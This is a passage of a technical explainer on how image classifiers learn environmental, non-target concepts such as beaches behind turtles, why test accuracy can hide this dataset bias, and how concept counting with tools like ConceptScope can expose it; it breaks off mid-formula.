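# Using environmental, non-target concepts to expose dataset bias in image classifiers

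## What environmental concepts are and how classifiers learn them

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns the name of something in it, such as "canoe" or "hummingbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their categories from large collections of labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These photographs also show the objects' surroundings, such as the sand around a turtle or the feeder beside a hummingbird, and a network can learn these along with the animal. An environmental concept is a feature that a classifier has learned to associate with a class but that is not part of the object itself. Since the network learns these associations from its training photographs, an environmental concept can help an investigator find a skew in how people gathered them.

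### How training works

Training starts from photographs that already carry a label. The network converts the pixel values of a photograph into a long list of numbers, passes the list through a series of layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layer before, and ends with a probability for every class it knows. A formula called the loss then scores these probabilities against the labels. For N photographs the usual choice, cross-entropy, is

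L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) the probability that the network gives to that label. Before averaging, a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6. The training algorithm works out how a small change to each of the network's internal weights would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

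The loss depends on a photograph only through the probability the network gives to its label. If one network recognises turtles by their shells and another by the sand around them, but both give the same probabilities for every training photograph, their losses are equal. Nothing in the loss moves training from the second network towards the first, because no term marks which pixels show the turtle. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024), a survey of the problem, makes the same point about networks that learn to separate waterbirds from landbirds. They are trained on pictures and labels, without an explanation of what makes a bird one or the other.

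Developers normally check a trained classifier on a test set of photographs held back from training. They usually make this set by splitting one collection at random, so the test photographs resemble the training photographs even in irrelevant respects. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows what this can hide, using a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all fit the training pictures,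 and an ordinary test cannot tell them apart. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have learned the positional rule, because it treats a shape much the same wherever it appears.

Networks often do not settle on the object. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, a "simplicity bias" in which networks under standard training tend to adopt simple features that lower the loss, such as colour, texture and background, ahead of harder ones. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once the background lets the network fit most of the photographs confidently, the loss on those photographs flattens and little signal remains for learning the object.

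With cross-entropy loss, the gradient a photograph produces on the score of its correct class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This quantity falls from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 99%. If a beach alone brings most turtle photographs to 99%, those photographs provide almost no further gradient for learning about shells. The few photographs without a beach still produce large gradients, but the network may fit them by memorising each one.

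Simplicity doesn't fully explain why networks learn shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks took the shortcut although it was no easier to learn, and they note that networks also favour it when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. A turtle's shell may be half buried or turned away from the camera, for example, which makes it a noisier feature than sand that fills the frame.

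### The leatherback turtle in ImageNet

The standard dataset for this kind of training is ImageNet. Its most widely used version, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes, with over a million training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers generally test on the validation photographs because the test labels are not public.

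*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how ImageNet's creators entered the names of a class into several search engines and used the search term as the proposed label for each picture returned. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then confirmed that the picture contained the object. Nobody was assigned to check what else was in the picture, or whether the objects appeared in a fair range of places.

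*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) presents an automatic method for counting visual concepts in a dataset and reports that about 75% of the images in the class "leatherback sea turtle" come from beaches and only 15% from underwater. Leatherbacks feed in the open sea and come to beaches to breed, so the proportions probably reflect where people photograph turtles more than where turtles live.

The validation photographs came from a close copy of the same procedure, up to three years later, so a classifier that had learned beaches would probably be tested on beaches again. Photographs of turtles on sand are matched images, meaning that their background is the usual one for their class in the training data, while photographs of turtles in open water are mismatched images. Choi and Lim point out that searching test images for failures cannot uncover this kind of bias if the test set has no mismatched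 images.

Dataset bias is a skew in how people collected images that links a class to features it need not have. This link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins. World-induced correlations also exist outside the dataset, as with waterbirds, which spend more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the images were collected. The turtle class seems to have some of both, since leatherbacks do visit beaches but don't spend three quarters of their lives there.

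White sharks are a purer example of sampling bias. According to *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), a large fraction of ImageNet's training images of white sharks contain cages, because the divers who take the photographs need protection, and the classifier in that study had learned to associate cages with the shark.

Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. ImageNet-1k has classes for lakesides and valleys, and for these classes the classifier should recognise the scenery.

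### Target, context and environmental concepts

A target concept is a visual feature that belongs to the labelled object, such as a turtle's shell or head. A context concept is any non-target feature present in images of the class, such as sand, surf or a bystander, whether or not a classifier uses it. Choi and Lim distinguish the two by whether recognition suffers when the feature is missing. They reserve "bias concept" for a context concept that appears disproportionately often with a class, as sand does with turtles, again regardless of whether a classifier uses it.

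Environmental concepts are non-target concepts that show up when a trained network has learned an unintended association. The term in this sense comes from *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* by Amjad, Göller and colleagues (2026). The paper appeared in the proceedings of IARIA's *EXPLAINABILITY 2025* conference, held in Barcelona in October 2025, and an openly available version followed in August 2026. According to the paper, an environmental concept "may reflect dataset bias or mislearning". For example, a beach in the explanation of "turtle" is a reason to inspect the photographs, though the inspection may find nothing wrong with them.

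Other researchers use different terms for overlapping ideas. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a visual feature "spurious" if most of the crowd workers judged it to be a separate object or part of the background, such as the water behind an albatross. Steinmann and colleagues use "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. They treat "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading people's faces, as the same thing. A bias concept, unlike a shortcut, can therefore exist in a dataset that has never been used to train a network.

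Amjad and colleagues look for environmental concepts with concept-based explanations, methods that describe a network's decisions by recognisable features instead of single pixels. Many such methods use concept vectors. Each layer of a network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept vector is a direction in that space that represents one concept. To find one for sand, a common method is to run pictures with and without sand through the network, fit a flat boundary between the two sets of points, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary. The further a new photograph's point lies along that direction, the more strongly the photograph registers as sandy.

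The quality of the vector depends on the pictures used to compute it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that vectors from this procedure often separate the pictures accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) raises the same concern about backgrounds. A vector for "fox" can partly encode the road or field behind the foxes, so a tool that uses such vectors to find background bias can itself be biased by backgrounds.

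### One label or several

ImageNet uses single-label classification, in which each photograph has one correct class. The classifier assigns the classes probabilities that sum to 1, and anything in the picture besides the labelled object is context. Many photographs do not fit this single-label scheme well. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and they found a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least eleven other classes.

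In multi-label classification, the network gives a separate yes or no for each class, so one street scene can be labelled "person", "car" and "backpack" at once. The object for one label is then part of the environment for another. Amjad and colleagues use the 20 most frequent labels in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. A person appears in 91% of the images with a backpack, while a backpack appears in only about 8% of the images with a person. Seeing a person is therefore weak evidence of a backpack, although the absence of people is fair evidence against one. A network that uses this correlation to lower its loss has learned to base its backpack predictions partly on people. Experimenters also cannot treat everything outside the backpack as background, because erasing the person would change the correct answer for "person".

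### Presence, representation and reliance

Three claims about the sand are easy to confuse. Presence means that sand is common in the turtle photographs, which we can check by counting the photographs that contain it. Representation means that the network encodes sand, which we can test by predicting from its activations whether new pictures contain sand. Reliance means that the network's answer changes with the sand, which we can test by altering the sand, leaving the turtle alone, and measuring how the probability of "turtle" changes.

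Presence does not guarantee reliance, since a network could see sand behind most of its turtles and still answer from the shell. Representation does not guarantee it either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this one of their principles for studying networks: researchers may be able to recover information from a network although it plays no part in the network's behaviour, and the common check is to remove or change the information and see whether the behaviour follows. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) puts the point formally. Let M be a feature of the image and f the classifier's answer. It is possible to recover M from the activations even though

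P(f | do(M = m₁)) = P(f | do(M = m₂))

for every pair of values m₁ and m₂, where "do" means that an experimenter sets the feature by hand. With sand as M, the activations register whether there is sand, and swapping sand for water leaves the answer where it was.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a gap between what a network represents and what it relies on. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, to count black shapes. To measure representation, they fitted a linear classifier to read the count from the activations. To measure reliance, they copied a patch's activations from one picture into the network's processing of another. In the final layers, the linear classifier read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches did not change the network's answer.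 In the middle layers, the classifier recovered the count poorly, yet copying a single patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. Whether a linear classifier can read a feature from the activations therefore does not establish whether the network uses that feature. The experiments all used one trained network and synthetic pictures of squares and rectangles, so they show that representation and reliance can differ but give little evidence of how often they do in classifiers of ordinary photographs.

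*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions in activation space, one for locating the concept in an image and one for measuring how the prediction responds to it. Reliance on a concept can also be visible without examining the network's internals. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows ten pictures of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled every one "hummingbird".

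Different kinds of evidence support different claims about environmental concepts. Arithmetic shows how a classifier can depend on the scene and still score well. Counts establish which environmental concepts are present in the training data. Concept explanations mostly show what a network represents, while tests that vary a concept inside a trained network come closer to showing what it relies on. Removing the object from an image or replacing its background tests reliance more directly, though the editing itself may also affect the classifier's predictions. Real photographs of objects in unusual places avoid this problem, but they may differ from typical photographs in more than the background. Finally, if a classifier does better on images of objects in unusual scenes after developers weaken its dependence on the scene, that dependence probably contributed to its earlier errors.

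## Why accuracy can be high when the bias is strong

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier names correctly, so it mostly reflects performance on the most common kind of image in the test set. If nearly all the test photographs show objects in their usual surroundings, a classifier can rely heavily on those surroundings and still score well.

### A worked example

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, illustrates the problem with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. The cows usually stand on grass and the camels on sand.

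Suppose a hypothetical collection has equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. For each animal, 95% of the photographs are matched images, and the other 5% show it against the other animal's usual background. If a developer draws 1,000 test photographs from this collection, about 950 will be matched and 50 mismatched.

A classifier that uses only the background predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It gets all 950 matched photographs right and all 50 mismatched ones wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. On a test set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched photographs, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

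A classifier that uses both the animal and the background might be right on 99% of matched photographs and 60% of mismatched ones. Its score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%. A third classifier ignores the background and is right on 92% of both kinds. A developer who chooses by test score will choose the classifier that uses both, because it scores about five points higher, even though it fails on two out of every five mismatched photographs.

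This ranking depends on the share of matched images in the test set. If that share is m, the mixed classifier scores 99m + 60(1 − m) percent, or 60 + 39m. It ties with the object-only classifier when 60 + 39m = 92, or m = 32/39 (about 82%), and the object-only classifier scores higher when the share is below that.

| Matched share of the test set | Background only | Mixed | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
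| 95% | 95% | 97.05% | 92% |
| 82% | 82% | 91.98% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 79.5% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 61.95% | 92% |

The developer cannot infer the accuracy on mismatched photographs from the average, because they make up only 5% of the total. An average of 97.05% is compatible with any accuracy on them from 41% to 100%, where 41% is the case in which the classifier gets every matched photograph right. Scoring the 50 mismatched photographs separately would help, but 50 is a small sample. If the classifier gets 30 of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

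Changing the share of matched images can reverse the ranking of two classifiers only if the one that does better on matched images does worse on mismatched ones. A classifier that does better on both will have higher accuracy on any mixture of the two.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same structure. The label depends on a shape, and a colour agrees with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy approaches 99%, while its test accuracy drops to 14%. A classifier that uses only the shape stays near 85% on both. A classifier that used only the colour would score 2% on the test data at p = 0.98, so the ordinary classifier still made some use of the shape.

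*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar reversal after adding artificial correlations of varying strength to its training data. When the correlation was extreme, a model trained the ordinary way relied on it completely and scored worse than chance once the researchers flipped the correlation.

### Why the best predictor uses the background

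A correctly trained classifier can end up like the mixed one, because using the background gives the highest accuracy on photographs drawn from this collection. A short calculation shows how much weight the background should get.

Let o stand for what the animal looks like in a photograph and b for the background. If o and b are independent given the class, meaning that cows on sand look no different from cows on grass and likewise for camels, Bayes' rule gives

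P(cow | o, b) / P(camel | o, b) = [P(cow) / P(camel)] × [P(o | cow) / P(o | camel)] × [P(b | cow) / P(b | camel)]

The last two brackets are likelihood ratios. Each divides how often the evidence appears with cows by how often it appears with camels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence from the background adds to the evidence from the animal. The classes are balanced, so the first bracket is 1 and has no effect. Grass appears behind 95% of cows and 5% of camels, a ratio of 19 to 1 in favour of "cow", and sand has the same ratio in favour of "camel".

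Suppose a photograph shows a partly hidden cow lying on sand, and the cow's visible features favour "cow" by 10 to 1. The sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 10 for "camel". That answer is wrong for this photograph but is the best guess, because of every 29 photographs in the collection with this evidence, 19 show camels. If the cow is in plain view and its features favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the sand cuts the odds to about 53 to 1, still in favour of "cow". The background therefore matters most when the object is hard to make out.

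The background's ratio of 19 to 1 is strong compared with the evidence available to the object-only classifier. A single yes-or-no clue that is right 92% of the time has a ratio of 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. If the animal's appearance amounted to one such clue, the background would outweigh it whenever the two disagreed, and the background-only classifier would be the best predictor for the collection.

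The evidence from the animal is stronger in some photographs than in others. Suppose its log likelihood ratio follows a bell curve for each class, scaled so that the animal alone gives the right answer 92% of the time. Adding the background's log ratio of 2.94 gives a predictor that is right on 99.3% of matched images and 64% of mismatched ones, for an average of 97.5%. No classifier can exceed that average on this collection under these assumptions, so the invented figures of 99% and 60% are close to what perfect training would produce.

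*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the predictor with the lowest expected loss on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and fail on another. Expected loss is an average over the whole distribution, not just a sample, so collecting more photographs of the same kind would not solve the problem.

The argument holds only if some photographs don't show the animal clearly enough to identify it, since otherwise the background would add nothing. Also, the animal's appearance and the background are only approximately independent within a class. Tall grass may hide a cow's legs, for instance, so the animal's appearance carries some information about the background. The exact calculation would use the probability of the background given both the class and the animal's appearance, and the background's contribution could be larger or smaller than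 19 to 1.

The ratio also depends on how common the background is in similar-looking classes. A background that is common in one class is strong evidence for that class only if it is rare in the classes that look like it. By Choi and Lim's count, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches. If, hypothetically, 25% of the photographs of a similar turtle also showed beaches, a beach would favour "leatherback" over that turtle by only 3 to 1.

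### When training relies on the background even more

The best predictor in the example gets 64% of mismatched images right. A trained network may do worse, because training does not necessarily weigh the two sources of evidence correctly. The usual explanation is simplicity bias. The network learns to use the grass long before it can recognise a cow from any angle, and because the loss is then already low, further training does little to correct the weighting.

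Support for this explanation is mixed. The survey by Steinmann and colleagues, which summarises other researchers' experiments, presents it as one of several explanations. For example, when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, the shortcut can be the better predictor on the training data. The likelihood ratios then explain why a model relies on it, without any bias towards simplicity.

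The survey adds that networks with very many weights are especially prone to shortcuts because they can memorise the exceptions. A smaller network would need a general rule to classify cows on sand, and the obvious rule is to recognise the cow. A large network can instead memorise the few training photographs of cows on sand, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help it classify new ones.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a theoretical guarantee that a network will rely on a spurious feature to a certain degree. The guarantee holds only when the group of training examples that contradict the feature is small enough. The required size depends on the feature's magnitude, roughly how large a signal it produces in the network's input. When the magnitude is smaller, the contradicting group must also be smaller to cause the same level of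 failure. A background that fills most of the frame would presumably count as a large signal, although the theorem concerns a simplified model, not photographs.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test of background reliance is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used the outlines in the CUB dataset to cut birds out of their photographs, then pasted each bird onto a photograph from another dataset showing an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

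In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The rarest of the four combinations of bird type and background is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 images. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that combinations rare in training have enough images for a reliable measurement.

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues also reported an average, weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. This gives the score that an ordinary random split would have produced.

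With standard training, a ResNet50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the group on which standard training fails. This group makes up 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error rate in it lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

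The likelihood ratios help explain why accuracy is lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on water. If the 56 images of waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. Landbirds then outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only about 6 to 1 on water backgrounds. Judging by background alone, the odds against the correct class are therefore much higher for a waterbird on land.

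The network classified every training image in all four groups correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It fitted those 56 without learning a rule that worked for new images, which is what we would expect if it had memorised them. Sagawa and colleagues also tried two ways of stopping the network from fitting the training set perfectly, and both greatly reduced its accuracy on the worst group.

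| Standard loss on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the training set | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% |

From the first row to the last, average accuracy falls by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53.3, so the three classifiers would look similar to someone who saw only the averages.

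The network trained for a single pass over the data comes close to the background-only classifier of the worked example. This fits the idea that networks learn backgrounds before birds, but it does not prove that they prefer simple features. Early in training, the network has only weak evidence about the bird, so even without such a preference its best policy is to follow the background and the more common class.

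Later experiments found a similar gap. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% on the worst group and 90.7% on average for standard training. The lower average may reflect a different weighting of the groups. The paper also reports results for a version of the dataset in which every training image is matched. Worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4%, though it varied considerably between runs, and average accuracy fell to 74.8%. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% on the mismatched groups, so the network had evidently learned something about birds, even though the background alone would have been enough to fit the training set.

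Waterbirds has limits as a model of real photographs. Its designers chose the 95% figure, and the birds are cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that Waterbirds contains a single shortcut, the background, while real collections may contain several. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels.

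The same paper shows that worst-group accuracy is also an average, so it can hide differences within a group. A classifier might recognise gulls on land but not albatrosses on land, and a single figure for waterbirds on land would not reveal this. When the researchers changed the mix of species within the smallest groups, most methods lost worst-group accuracy, and the score of one that had done very well on the original dataset fell by about 34.7%.

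### Accuracy with several labels per image

Accuracy can be high for another reason in multi-label classification, where it is often defined as the share of the network's yes-or-no answers that are right. Most labels are absent from most images, so most of the correct answers are "no". If a dataset has 20 labels and each image shows 2 of them, a network that always answers "no" is right 18 times out of 20 and scores 90%. With 80 labels and 3 present, it would score 96.25%.

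Researchers therefore report other measures too. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the labels present that the network finds, so a network that always answers "no" has a recall of zero. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Amjad and colleagues, for example, report an accuracy of 82.85% and a precision of 58.84 for one of their networks, but they don't state which definition of accuracy they used.

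Images without a given label don't inflate precision and recall, but these measures do not reveal reliance on the scene. In the COCO images that Amjad and colleagues used, 91% of images with a backpack also show a person. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 images contain a backpack (an invented figure), and that a network finds every backpack in images with people and none in images without them. It misses the backpack in four or five images, so its accuracy for "backpack" is about 99.5% and its recall is about 91%, which both look good. The failure lowers average accuracy over 20 labels by about 0.02 percentage points. It only becomes obvious if someone computes recall separately for backpacks without people, where it is zero.

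### Does higher accuracy predict robustness?

A large body of evidence seems to suggest that test accuracy is a better guide to how a classifier will do on unfamiliar images than the discussion so far implies. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared in-distribution accuracy, measured on test images drawn the same way as the training images, with out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on images from a different source. It covered more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks.

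"Accuracy on the Line" plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on the original dataset on one axis and its accuracy on the new dataset on the other. Both accuracies were first put through the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% among 162 models of satellite images tested on later years. Models generally did worse on the new images, but those that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

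The relation was weaker in some cases. The study's most direct test of new backgrounds used wildlife photos from fixed cameras, each with its own scene, angle and lighting. At new camera locations, the line explained 88.1% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%.

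Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the straight line. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. Moving to the new dataset multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen independently of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data)

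where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the push hardly affects its answers.

Swapping grass and sand, by contrast, changes the background, which classifiers trained on the collection have learned to use. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the relation can break down badly if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the change. Reversing the backgrounds has much the same effect, even though nobody chose that change with the classifiers in mind.

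Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) build their objection on this kind of reversal in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that the straight line appears because most benchmarks keep the link between the spurious feature and the label in both the training and test images. If cows stand on grass in both sets, a classifier that uses grass gains accuracy on both. They derive conditions under which a new test set can expose reliance on spurious features, and show that the strong positive relation should disappear under these conditions. Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined still show it, so they conclude that those benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring this kind of robustness.

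The table of invented classifiers shows the same pattern. When 95% of the images are matched, the mixed classifier is the most accurate and the object-only classifier the least. A new test set with the same proportion of matched images would preserve that order, and researchers might conclude that accuracy predicts robustness. But the object-only classifier is the most accurate when 5% of the images are matched, and the background-only classifier is the least accurate.

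At least one of Miller's datasets fits this account. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, notes that the satellite test images come from later years than the training images but do not reverse the spurious correlations found in training. The high correlation on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore spurious features.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases in which out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They trained networks on Waterbirds with several standard methods, repeated each run with ten random seeds and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the data. They found a clear trade-off. The two accuracies peaked at different points in training, so a developer who stopped at the highest in-distribution accuracy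 would keep a less robust network.

They also suggest why earlier studies missed this. On the tissue slides, they retrained the last layer of ten networks many times, for one to ten passes, and found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. The pattern vanished when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. A study that includes only finished models, all trained in the usual way, may contain no classifiers with lower in-distribution accuracy but greater robustness.

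Accuracy on the minority group need not rise or fall linearly with accuracy on the majority group. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared the two within a dataset and found a curved relation that it calls a "moon shape". Fitting a straight line to such data tends to overestimate accuracy on the minority group, particularly when spurious correlations are present.

Even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy across a whole benchmark, the benchmark can contain images on which better in-distribution models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for such images. The subsets it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning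 metrics*, an article from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), gives an example from this work in which chest X-ray models that improved overall became worse at diagnosing patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

A method that searches for such images will usually find a few by chance, so the size of the subsets matters more than their existence. Their stability also matters. Li (2026) notes in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* that the pattern in these subsets persisted for models that were not used to select them.

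Li's own experiment is a useful check on the claim that rankings flip. He pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the combination on which they were least accurate. He then tested the other half on that combination with new photographs. Their mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random combinations. Some classifiers changed places, but the hardest combination did not reverse, by Li's criterion, any reliable lead that one classifier had over another across all the backgrounds.

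This result does not contradict the worked example, where the arithmetic showed that a classifier that is better on both kinds of image keeps its lead on any mixture. Li's classifiers range widely in accuracy, from 63.1% to 88.9% on ImageNet, and all of them learned from photographs with similar biases. They may not include anything like the object-only classifier. Salaudeen and colleagues have in mind a reversal of the correlations in ImageNet, and Li's hardest combination does not reverse them.

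Miller's straight lines are therefore largely compatible with the arguments against them. Among conventionally trained classifiers, the one with the higher test score will probably do better on new images that keep roughly the same relation between object and scene. The lines do not show that any of these classifiers would remain accurate if that relation changed.

Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets where strong spurious correlations define the groups. Several of the methods were also tested on groups without a strong spurious correlation, and there they did not fail in this way. A network that has learned to associate sand with camels may be quite confident when it mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel,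 so its confidence gives little warning of the error.

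## Counting scene concepts in the training data

An investigator can directly measure how closely a dataset ties a class to its surroundings by counting the context concepts in the training photographs. This requires neither a trained classifier nor mismatched test images. Test accuracy and confidence, by contrast, describe a classifier's answers, and both can be high despite bias when nearly all the available photographs are matched images.

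### Shares and ratios

The simplest measure is p(c|y), the share of photographs of class y that contain concept c. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs contain a beach. A high share doesn't establish a link between the concept and the class, because the concept may be just as common in photographs of other classes.

Suppose a collection has ten classes of 100 photographs each, and one of the classes is turtles. The counts in this table are invented.

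| Concept | Turtle photographs with it | Other photographs with it | Ratio of the two shares | Chance that a photograph with it shows a turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 1 | 10% |
| Sand | 75 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Tape measure | 10 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 90 | 91% |

Sky appears in a larger share of the turtle photographs than any other concept, but it does not help to recognise turtles, because 10% of photographs with sky show a turtle, the same as in the whole dataset. Among photographs with sand, 62.5% show a turtle. The ratio in the fourth column is the likelihood ratio that set the weights of grass and sand in the cow and camel example.

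The ratio is not enough either. Tape measures, which might appear because biologists measure nesting turtles, have the highest ratio but could help identify only ten turtle photographs. Their absence is almost uninformative, since 90% of the turtle photographs and 99.9% of the others lack one. Sand is absent from 25% of the turtle photographs and 95% of the others, so its absence favours "not a turtle" by 3.8 to 1. A ratio based on a rare concept is also unstable. If one more of the other 900 photographs contained a tape measure, the ratio would drop from 90 to 45.

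Pooling the other nine classes can also hide differences between them. If all 45 of the other sandy photographs show crabs, sandy turtle photographs outnumber sandy crab photographs by only 75 to 45, but sand rules out the other eight classes completely. It is therefore safer to compare a class with each of the others separately, starting with those that look most like it.

### Finding the concepts

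Counting the photographs that contain sand requires labels for sand, which few collections have. A low-effort substitute is to caption every photograph with a vision-language model and then search the captions. Choi and Lim tested this with two captioning models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, on six datasets whose images already had labels for features such as textures, backgrounds and actions. They used a language model to classify whether each caption implied the feature.

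For the four types of background in Waterbirds, BLIP-2's captions had a precision of 0.79 but a recall of 0.25. When a caption implied a background, it was usually right, but most captions left the background out. For example, the caption for a photograph of a girl holding a bird among bamboo mentioned the girl and the bird but not the bamboo.

Low recall distorts the shares more than the ratios. If captions mentioned sand in only a quarter of the photographs that contain it, a true share of 75% would be measured as 19%. The ratio between classes would not change if captions omitted sand at the same rate in every class, but a captioning model may be more likely to mention sand when there is little else in the photograph to describe.

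Choi and Lim's own method, ConceptScope, did better on the same backgrounds, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.77. Its F1 score averaged 0.72 across all six datasets, compared with 0.58 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.43 for BLIP-2. LLaVA-NeXT did slightly better on human actions, which captions tend to mention.

### How ConceptScope works

ConceptScope, published in October 2025, starts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar lists of numbers. CLIP resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. One of its later layers represents each patch with 1,024 numbers.

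These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, so Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that rewrites each patch's list z as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder computes

f(z) = ReLU(W_encᵀ z)

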